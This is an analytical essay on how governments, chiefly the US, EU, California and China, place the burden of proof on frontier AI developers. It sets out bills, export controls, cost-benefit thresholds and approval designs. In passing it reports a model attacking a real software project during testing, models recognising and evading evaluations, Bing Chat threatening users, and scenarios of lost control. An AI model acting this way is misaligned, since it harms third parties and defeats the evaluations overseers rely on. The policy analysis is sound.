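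The order that Trump signed in June was much weaker. Developers may voluntarily submit a frontier model to the government for a 30-day review before release, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

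On 12 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, the government issued a much blunter measure. This temporary export control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model.

The main US export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, so a company has far less chance of making the government defend its evidence. The government can therefore act quickly against a dangerous model, in contrast to EPA's long and unsuccessful effort to restrict methylene chloride, but it can also act quickly against a harmless one. Export controls also do nothing about misuse by Americans.

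In September the administration went back to voluntary measures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

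A White House task force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so the warning carries no specific penalty.

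On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and standards for internal controls and board reviews should follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor haven't yet been fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The auditors can't do much until those areas are defined.

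The accord could still work better than its legal status suggests. EPA's voluntary data programme of 1998 drew a good response, probably because most of the chemical industry joined at once. Six companies are easier to keep together than an entire industry. The companies also know that the government has cut off access to an AI model before, which makes it harder for them to treat the government's voluntary reviews as optional.

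### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal bills go further than any American law in force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. But they place the burden of proof quite differently.

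#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject.

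*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out what the July version of the bill would require. Large developers would have to file a safety framework, join a public register and undergo an independent audit every year. All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they released a new or substantially modified model. The bill would also require reports of critical safety incidents, and most of the triggers for a report do not require actual harm. A near miss like the one in July would therefore be more likely to reach the regulator than it is under California's law.

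The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Developers could otherwise release models without permission, so the government would have to act first to stop or limit one.

Trahan outlined a revised version in November. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, which deals with Bullock's main objection, and it adds recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. Obernolte had not signed on by early December. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the Code of Practice, it relies heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves, though an outside auditor would check whether developers follow them.

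#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models. The Act would shift the burden of proof more than the other two bills, because a model with inconclusive results would stay off the market unless the regulator accepted them.

Unlike REACH authorisation, which applies only to listed chemicals, MONITOR would cover every advanced model, whether or not it was suspected of being dangerous. It is closer to EPA's review of new chemicals since 2016. Because of EPA's backlog, many new chemicals have waited more than a year for a decision. A frontier model that waited that long under MONITOR would be out of date before anyone could use it.

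This is avoidable because there are few developers. If five of them each released six models a year, and every review took one team eleven weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, the thirty reviews would need seven teams, which is affordable. But each developer would release a model every two months, so it would often have two under review at once. The regulator would need either faster reviews for minor updates or a rule on which updates don't need review.

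The June order made review voluntary, whereas under MONITOR a company that ignored it would commit an offence. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This fairly describes the pressure on companies but understates the legal change.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

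The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argues that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs says the bill's emergency power to stop a model is for "serious and immediate danger".

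A developer would have to satisfy the government's standards before releasing a model, so the burden of proof would fall mostly on the developer. But to stop a model in an emergency, the government would presumably have to show that the danger was serious and immediate. A slow-moving threat might not qualify, even if it was large.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much goes into developing them, and require that people keep a meaningful role in the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The closest equivalent in chemical law is EPA's power to cap the quantity of a chemical, which EPA can use only after finding an unreasonable risk.

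Companies would pay civil penalties for violations and would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability matters when regulators miss something. If Mythos 5's malicious code had damaged the software project it attacked, the maintainer might have had a claim against Anthropic. Anthropic could have replied that UK AISI had left the internet connection on and some safety filters off, and a court would have had to decide who was responsible for the attack. A good liability rule needs to cover such disputes, because developers often don't control how others run their models.

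The main weakness of the draft is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. If developers advanced at METR's central estimate of the pace at Anthropic, they would by then have made about as much progress as three years would have brought at the old pace. Until then, the government could stop models but would lack most of the testing it needs to decide when to do so.

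A CSIS comparison that ran to June 2026 concluded that the shutdown provision in SB 1047 had lost support and that the strictest state bills had failed. By December, all three federal bills and the California report included some power to block or shut down a model. None of these proposals is law yet, but opinion has moved much faster than it did on chemicals, where Congress waited forty years to amend TSCA.

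### China's filing rules

Under Chinese rules dating from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. The authorities test services and can refuse them, so what is officially a filing works more like a licence, and the company has to satisfy the authorities before launch.

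China places a heavy burden of proof on developers, but its tests concentrate on the content of a model's answers, especially about politics, and much less on whether the model could help with a cyberattack or act against its developers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. China has no general AI law, though its government has been planning one for several years.

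### A precautionary Europe and a reactive America?

CSIS concluded that EU law covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than the law of any US state, and its fines are far larger. The EU therefore has the most comprehensive regime for frontier AI in the West.

Both the EU and California let a developer release a model even if its test results are ambiguous. After release, the European Commission can act on a serious concern, while California can act only if the developer has broken a promise. The EU's AI rules are therefore more precautionary than California's, but much less so than the EU's rules on listed chemicals.

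The federal government is the biggest exception to the usual pattern. It blocked access to Mythos and Fable because of what they might enable people to do. It did so without a statute designed for the purpose or a standard it had to meet, so it may act very differently next time. MONITOR and SAFE would codify some of this power, and either would put a heavier burden of proof on developers than the EU AI Act does. New chemicals are a similar exception in chemical law.

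| Law or measure | Before release | To block a model | Nearest chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer tests, judges the risk itself and reports | Commission must substantiate a serious concern | REACH registration, followed by restriction |
| California, New York | Developer publishes a framework and a report | No power in the frontier AI laws | REACH registration without restriction |
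| Illinois | Same, with compulsory outside evaluation | No general approval requirement | REACH registration with an outside check |
| June 2026 order and White House accord | Voluntary review and audits | No power in either | EPA's voluntary data programme of 1998 |
| June 2026 export directive | No fixed procedure | Government acts on national security grounds | None; one product at a time, under uncertainty |
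| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer files a framework and a report; annual audit | Government must issue an emergency order | REACH registration, with faster restriction |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer needs approval | Regulator can withhold approval | TSCA review of new chemicals since 2016 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests the model against its own standards | Government can refuse release, or stop a model in an emergency | TSCA review of new chemicals, with stronger testing |
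| China's filing rules | Developer must pass an assessment, mainly of content | Regulator can refuse the filing | TSCA review of new chemicals, for different risks |

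## The arguments for waiting for evidence and for acting before it

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) treat both statements as part of a broad movement for "evidence-based" AI policy, and reply that a government that demands too much evidence before acting may never get it. Both sides want evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is poor.

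### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, recommended "strategic forbearance" on AI in comments to the White House's science office. It wants governments to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they learn more. The argument has four premises:

1. Early rules fit badly, because nobody knows yet how people will use the technology.
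2. Bad rules are hard to get rid of.
3. Blocking a useful product also does harm.
4. The evidence will improve, so a later rule will be a better one.

ICLE gives several examples of rules that fit badly. US approval of medical devices assumes that a device won't change after approval, so a program that gets better at spotting tumours might need a new review for each improvement. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The road safety regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and GM gave up in 2020 without a decision. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) similarly argues that the approach to risk in AI laws suits older systems for analysing large datasets better than it suits general-purpose language models. It prefers rules for specific applications.

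The problems with the car and the medical device came from old rules that nobody had updated, so the two cases are better evidence for making rules flexible than for adopting rules late. Rules for specific applications would also miss some of the dangers of frontier AI. For example, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026, and no rule on medical or hiring software would have applied.

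Bad rules last, and so do weak ones. ICLE points out that a bad regulation stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas a bad product loses its customers. It cites research by Adam Thierer, who found that American telecommunications rules delayed digital networks and mobile phones in the 1980s and 1990s. TSCA was a weak law, and Congress took forty years to fix it. During that time, companies could sell old chemicals without testing them. ICLE proposes giving rules an expiry date and reviewing them regularly, which is a good remedy for entrenched rules. There is less reason to fear adopting a rule early if it expires after three years unless legislators renew it.

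The third premise is hard to dispute. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) gives the example of the "drug lag", in which strict testing of new medicines protects some patients from unsafe drugs but denies others drugs that would have helped them. People tend to overlook the second group because they notice losses more than missed gains. Similarly, a model that finds software vulnerabilities can help the people who fix them, so holding it back could leave hospitals open to attack for longer.

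The fourth premise is about the option value of waiting, economists' term for the advantage of deciding later with better information. Suppose a permanent rule would cost 10 and has an even chance of preventing harm worth 30 or preventing nothing. Adopting it now gains 5 on average. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, 4 of the 30 in harm will occur during that year. Waiting then gains 8 on average, because the government pays for the rule only if it is needed. If the harm during that year would instead be 14, waiting gains only 3, and the government should act now.

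Waiting is therefore valuable only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier research to list some of them: the possible loss must be limited, and there must still be a meaningful decision to make later. These conditions matter for governments too, and they hold fairly well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice but might not for a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

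ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing detailed rules to protect space tourists unless there was a serious incident, so that the industry could gain experience first. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations.

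This is a good precedent for letting people take risks with their own lives, because Congress postponed only the rules that protected passengers who had agreed to the risk. The FAA still licensed every launch, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards to protect the general public. Most people whom a cyberattack or an engineered virus would hurt have not agreed to the risk, so the closest equivalent for frontier AI would be a licence.

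### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions, and many arguments about it are confused because each side has a different version in mind. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment, contains a weak version that covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

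Sunstein borrows a finer classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Version | What it requires | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A regulator may act on a worrying test before anyone is hurt |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of the abilities that evaluators consider dangerous |
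| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless there is no appreciable risk | Developers must use the best known filters and security |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless its supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The model stays off the market until its developer shows this |

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, but he argues that a strong version, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries risks. Banning nuclear power guards against accidents but may mean burning more coal, which is also dangerous. Banning asbestos may lead manufacturers to use substitutes that also cause cancer. In his view, people think the strong principle gives them guidance only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

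The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* collects the replies to Sunstein. One is that he attacks a principle hardly anyone holds, since most versions apply only to severe harm. Another is that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal, so a regulator can usually tell which precaution matters more. The philosopher Daniel Steel disputes Sunstein's claim that the weak version is a truism. Steel reads it as barring governments from using any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the probabilities are unknown. The weak version does rule something out, then, because opponents have often argued against regulation on the grounds that a link to harm was unproven.

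These replies work for severe and lopsided risks. Sunstein's objection still applies to blocking a model because of what it might do without considering what people would lose. REACH authorisation largely avoids this problem because it lets companies argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. A law that required AI developers to show "no appreciable risk" would not allow that argument, and probably no frontier model could pass.

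### The case for acting first

The opposite argument has three premises:

1. Some of the harm that AI could do is irreversible.
2. A technology gets harder to control as its use spreads.
3. Unless the law requires companies to look for dangers, the evidence may never appear.

Option value can also favor acting early when the harm would be irreversible. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI, this could mean requiring developers to keep a new model on their own computers for its first few months. Delaying the release of the weights has drawbacks, but it lets the developer withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, which is impossible once the weights are public.

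Sunstein (2008) later raised a difficulty with this idea himself, observing in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A patient's death during a six-month delay to a medical AI model is irreversible too. It is more useful to ask which mistake is easier to correct. A regulator can lift a temporary hold, whereas a released pathogen goes on spreading. Even so, a hold may become hard to lift if officials fear being blamed for what happens next.

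Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take the argument from irreversible harm much further. They claim that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although scientists don't agree on how likely it is. They base this on the precautionary principle and the right to life. But they rely partly on general agreement that the risk is above zero, which is also true of many far-fetched disasters. A duty to act needs some minimum of plausibility. Many AI researchers consider the threat plausible, which is a better foundation for the argument.

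The second premise is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted him but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they were part of the internet's basic design by the time it became a commercial network.

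ICLE could reply that strict security rules in 1975 might have prevented the open internet that people value now, and nobody can rule that out. The California report also concedes that AI differs from the early internet, because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over how people use them. The premise is therefore strongest for models with published weights and models that other companies have built deeply into their own systems.

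Governments tend to act late. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that policy discussions began only after AI was in wide use. The reports hardly considered slowing or refusing its adoption, and industry had a disproportionate influence on the committees. Governments may not act promptly even once they have better evidence. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) notes that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits much later.

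The third premise extends Wagner's argument about chemical companies to AI developers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers not to describe a design's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. They also describe Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could learn little from the incident.

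Existing evidence is also lopsided for reasons other than concealment. Researchers study what they can easily measure, such as whether a model uses slurs, more than subtler effects on society. A good record can also mislead people about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

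The third premise is weaker for AI than for chemicals, because AI developers already publish far more about their products' dangers than chemical companies ever did, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to leave out. METR found that Anthropic, one of the more open developers, had understated how much its progress had sped up.

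### Rules that produce evidence

The third premise supports a duty to test and report, but doesn't by itself support a ban. Casper and colleagues base their proposal on this difference between process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, and substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, a rule that packets must list their ingredients is process regulation, while a ban on an ingredient is substantive. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that the worse the evidence is, the more a government needs process rules that produce it.

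Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, bring in outside assessors, monitor models after release and report incidents. Laws would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States had fully met only one of the 15 goals, by having a government AI institute. State laws have since covered several more, including reports on risk and on incidents.

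The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, takes a similar middle position. Newsom commissioned it when he vetoed SB 1047, and it came out in June 2025. It addresses what the first international report on AI safety called the "evidence dilemma": early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. It recommends more public disclosure, outside evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a system for reporting harm. It doesn't endorse any particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much the same approach.

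They also define evidence broadly. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Governments can similarly use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries to predict harm. In the decades before 1990, energy companies' own models predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies stressed the uncertainty in public. A government that counted only observed harm would have ignored those models even if it had seen them.

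The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In 2024 seventeen researchers, several of whom later worked on the California report, wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that article for setting milestones too vague to act on and for not disclosing five authors' ties to AI companies. The article's website later added a general note that some authors had other affiliations. Yet almost everything the California report recommends is also on Casper and colleagues' list. ICLE, too, describes holding off on regulation as an active way of gathering information. The two sides mainly disagree about whether companies should have to hand over that information. ICLE objects to a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, and wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies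 design and train models.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to process rules. The first is that the rules would burden developers too much. They reply that major developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. The second is that the rules would lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

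However, Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of process rules negligible. They have in mind a simple duty to register, which for an AI developer is mostly paperwork. REACH registration is also a process rule, but it cost enough to make some companies withdraw products, and many of the files were still poor. Frontier developers are much better able to afford the cost, but they could just as easily file poor reports if nobody checked them.

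One problem with waiting is that evidence doesn't lead to action on its own, as the long American failure to ban asbestos showed. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence: weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Legislators could write these steps into law in advance, so that a worrying result triggers a known response instead of a new debate.

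*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that a model's demonstrated capabilities trigger safety rules, and that effects on the economy trigger help for displaced workers. The difference makes sense because a government can still help people after they lose their jobs, while a rule against engineered viruses is of little use after a pandemic has started. Even so, the review warns against waiting for mass unemployment before building programmes to soften its effects.

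### How likely must harm be?

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence should be before a regulator blocks a product. Let p be the chance that the product would cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of blocking a product that is in fact harmless. Releasing the product has an expected loss of p × H. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because blocking is a mistake only if the product is harmless. The regulator should block when the first figure is larger, which is when

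p > C / (C + H).

"More likely than not", the test in the House draft on TSCA, is the right standard only if the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. If the harm would be nine times as bad as a mistaken ban, the threshold falls to 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

Suppose a new AI model has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 990, and that blocking it would cause a loss of 10 if it is harmless. The threshold for blocking is 10/(10 + 990), or 1%, so the regulator should block it. The expected loss is 49.5 if the regulator allows the release and 9.5 if it blocks it. Under a 50% standard, the regulator would have to allow the release, even though the expected loss is about five times as large.

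The regulator could also test the model first, at a cost of 2, and block it only if it fails. Suppose the test wrongly fails 10% of harmless models. The result then depends on how many dangerous models it catches:

| Choice | Cost of testing | Expected harm from a dangerous model | Expected cost of blocking a harmless model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
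| Test that catches 95% | 2 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Test that catches 80% | 2 | 9.9 | 0.95 | 12.9 |

Using the better test is better than a ban, while using the worse one does more harm than a ban. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 such models are dangerous. The worse test passes 100 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the harmless ones, so a model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. This is above the 1% threshold, so the regulator should block the model whether it passes or fails, and has wasted its money on the test. A model that passes the better test has only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator can allow its release.

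With these figures, testing is better than a ban only if the test catches at least 87% of dangerous models. Nobody knows whether current evaluations do, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. Each extra percentage point of dangerous models that the test misses adds about 0.5 to the expected loss, while each extra point of false alarms adds only about 0.1. Evaluators of very dangerous abilities should therefore prefer a test that raises too many false alarms to one that misses too many dangerous models.

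Running the worse test twice would catch 96% of dangerous models and reduce the expected loss to about 7.8 if the two results were independent. But a dangerous model that passes the first test because it detects that it is being tested will probably detect the second test too. A second test helps most when it works differently from the first, for example by examining the model's internal workings instead of its answers.

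People who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree about waiting if they differ on its size. Someone who puts the harm at 90 instead of 990 has a threshold of 10%, and would release the same model at the same 5% risk. If the harm is human extinction and H is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million. Almost any frightening story could then justify a ban, so Druzin and colleagues' argument needs a test of plausibility.

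### What the calculation leaves out

The first gap is that nobody knows p. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from human-level AI because there are no past cases to learn from. But a regulator doesn't need an exact figure. If credible estimates ran from 2% to 20%, all of them would be above the 1% threshold. If they ran from 0.1% to 20%, the regulator would have to decide which ones to trust without help from the formula.

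Some philosophers would then use a rule called maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, the largest possible loss is 10 from blocking and 990 from releasing, so anyone following maximin would block. Taken alone, the rule is far too cautious, because it would also reject a large, nearly certain gain to avoid the chance of a slightly worse outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions under which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks the rule is reasonable: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and the threats are realistic. People who expect AI to cure major diseases would say that the second condition isn't met.

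The calculation also treats release as a single decision, although regulators learn more as a technology develops. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which people expand the use of a technology and watch what happens, from learning by waiting, which is possible because some side effects take time to appear however few people use the technology. Learning by doing is risky if the expansion can't be reversed, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

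Koh and Sanguanmoo study a company that gains more than society does if a technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. They prove that a regulator can get the best possible guarantee against the worst case by capping how fast the company expands and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. This holds even though the company may know things the regulator doesn't, because if a company that is too keen on expansion chooses to expand more slowly than the cap allows, its reasons for caution also apply to society. The result depends on the regulator being able to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, and the model includes only one company.

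The third gap concerns rivals. Suppose the harm from a dangerous model would cross borders, while the benefits would stay in the country that released it. If there is a 90% chance that a foreign company will release an equally dangerous model anyway, blocking the model at home prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. That reduction is worth about 5, less than the 9.5 lost by blocking. With these figures, blocking alone makes sense only if the chance of a foreign release is below about 81%. But if people at home could also use the foreign model, they would lose less from a ban, and the original 1% threshold would still apply. In either case, an agreement between governments would help by making a foreign release less likely.

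Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying the leading developer so long that a rival catches up. Gan's scenario is based on judgments, not measurements, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The group thinks a rival would need about a year longer to catch up, so Gan sets the deadline at 30 months.

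To stay under the scenario's limit on monthly risk, the developer would have to halve the danger of its final model almost six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about three months, and the total of 17 months would leave time before the deadline. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and the developer would have to exceed the limit or miss the deadline. A regulator can't tell in advance which will happen, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

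## Regimes that combine both designs, tested on one model

A government could place different burdens of proof on different AI models. It could ask all developers for a little information, ask for more as their models become more capable, and require permission only for models that might cause a catastrophe.

### The parts of a mixed regime

Universal registration is the least burdensome part. Every developer above a low threshold tells the regulator that a model exists, how the company trained it and who can use it, but does not have to run any tests. If researchers later find a flaw in a common training method, the regulator knows which models to examine.

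Data requirements can then grow with a model's capability. Short screening tests can first show whether the model is capable enough to need a full study. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses needs no further study of that danger, while one that does better than most specialists needs a full study. REACH's rules on reproductive harm work in much the same way.

The regulator can require permission only for models whose full study shows a dangerous ability or fails to rule one out. For other concerns, it can use provisional measures, such as a 60-day hold that lapses unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons. A hold lets officials act on weak evidence without committing themselves for years. But renewal can become a habit, so a good law would require new evidence for each renewal.

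The thresholds and tests also need scheduled review, probably every six months if developers replace their models that often. All these duties have to begin when a developer first uses a model internally.

### Approval on the model of medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, and many people have proposed something similar for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes the company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

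Drug companies test more when approval depends on the results, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would. Even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application, because new drugs earn more than old ones. Both incentives would probably work on AI developers too, since they depend on regularly releasing new models.

Carpenter and Ezell name four areas where approval fits frontier AI badly:

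- It is hard to define the product. A drug is one molecule, but a model's abilities depend on its tools and instructions.
- Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone give probabilities.
- The harm may spread from one person to many others.
- Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and running one system.

The second difficulty is probably the worst. Drug regulators know where to look for most harms. Many medicines strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have developed standard measurements and statistics for liver damage. Evaluators have no comparable tools for a model that might deceive them.

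Medicines are also hard to sell in secret, because insurers generally pay only for products on an approved list. But an AI developer can use an unapproved model for its own research without outsiders finding out. On the other hand, approval seems to work best in an industry with few companies, and frontier AI has fewer than medicine.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval requirements for AI. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which suggests starting with registration and reporting and adding approval later. This advice was easier to follow in 2024 than it is now, because models have since become dangerous faster than tests have become reliable.

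### Approval on the model of aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new types of plane. A developer needs permission before training a model above a large compute threshold. It must describe the model, predict how its abilities will grow, and show that it has put agreed safety and security measures in place.

While the regulator monitors training, it also writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer runs these experiments after training. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a card stating how the developer may deploy the model and which safeguards the developer must maintain.

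The prediction is useful. If a developer expects a half-trained model to score 40% on a biology test and it scores 65%, the score itself may be harmless, but the regulator now knows that the developer can't predict what further training will do. The regulator can then ask for more safeguards before training continues.

*Certified Safe* identifies five difficulties with its scheme. Developers might use models internally without permission. The regulator has to write a complete list of requirements, and someone has to devise a reliable experiment for each. A compute threshold may not separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the process could slow innovation.

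The list and the experiments look hardest to get right. Aviation authorities can draw on decades of flights and accident investigations when they decide what a plane must withstand. AI regulators have less experience to draw on, and a model, unlike a plane, may behave better during a test.

### Private regulators with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry bodies with that skill don't answer to voters. They propose that the government decide what regulation must achieve, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

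A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI handles them. The regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a company operating in all of them might need only one regulator. The MONITOR Act's independent verification organisations would do a narrower version of this job.

The design suits frequent harms, which the government can count, much better than catastrophes. Suppose each private regulator oversees five developers, and each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe under a careful regulator and a 4% chance under a careless one. After three years, the careless regulator still has a 54% chance of having had no catastrophes. The government would have to judge it by test results and near misses instead, which requires much of the technical skill that the government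 was presumed to lack.

Competition could also weaken regulation, because developers would prefer a lenient regulator. A regulator with only five customers would lose a fifth of them if it failed one company and that company left. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this. They also say their model won't work everywhere, and frontier AI may be one of the harder places to try it.

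### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Clark works at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It instead outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the whole frontier.

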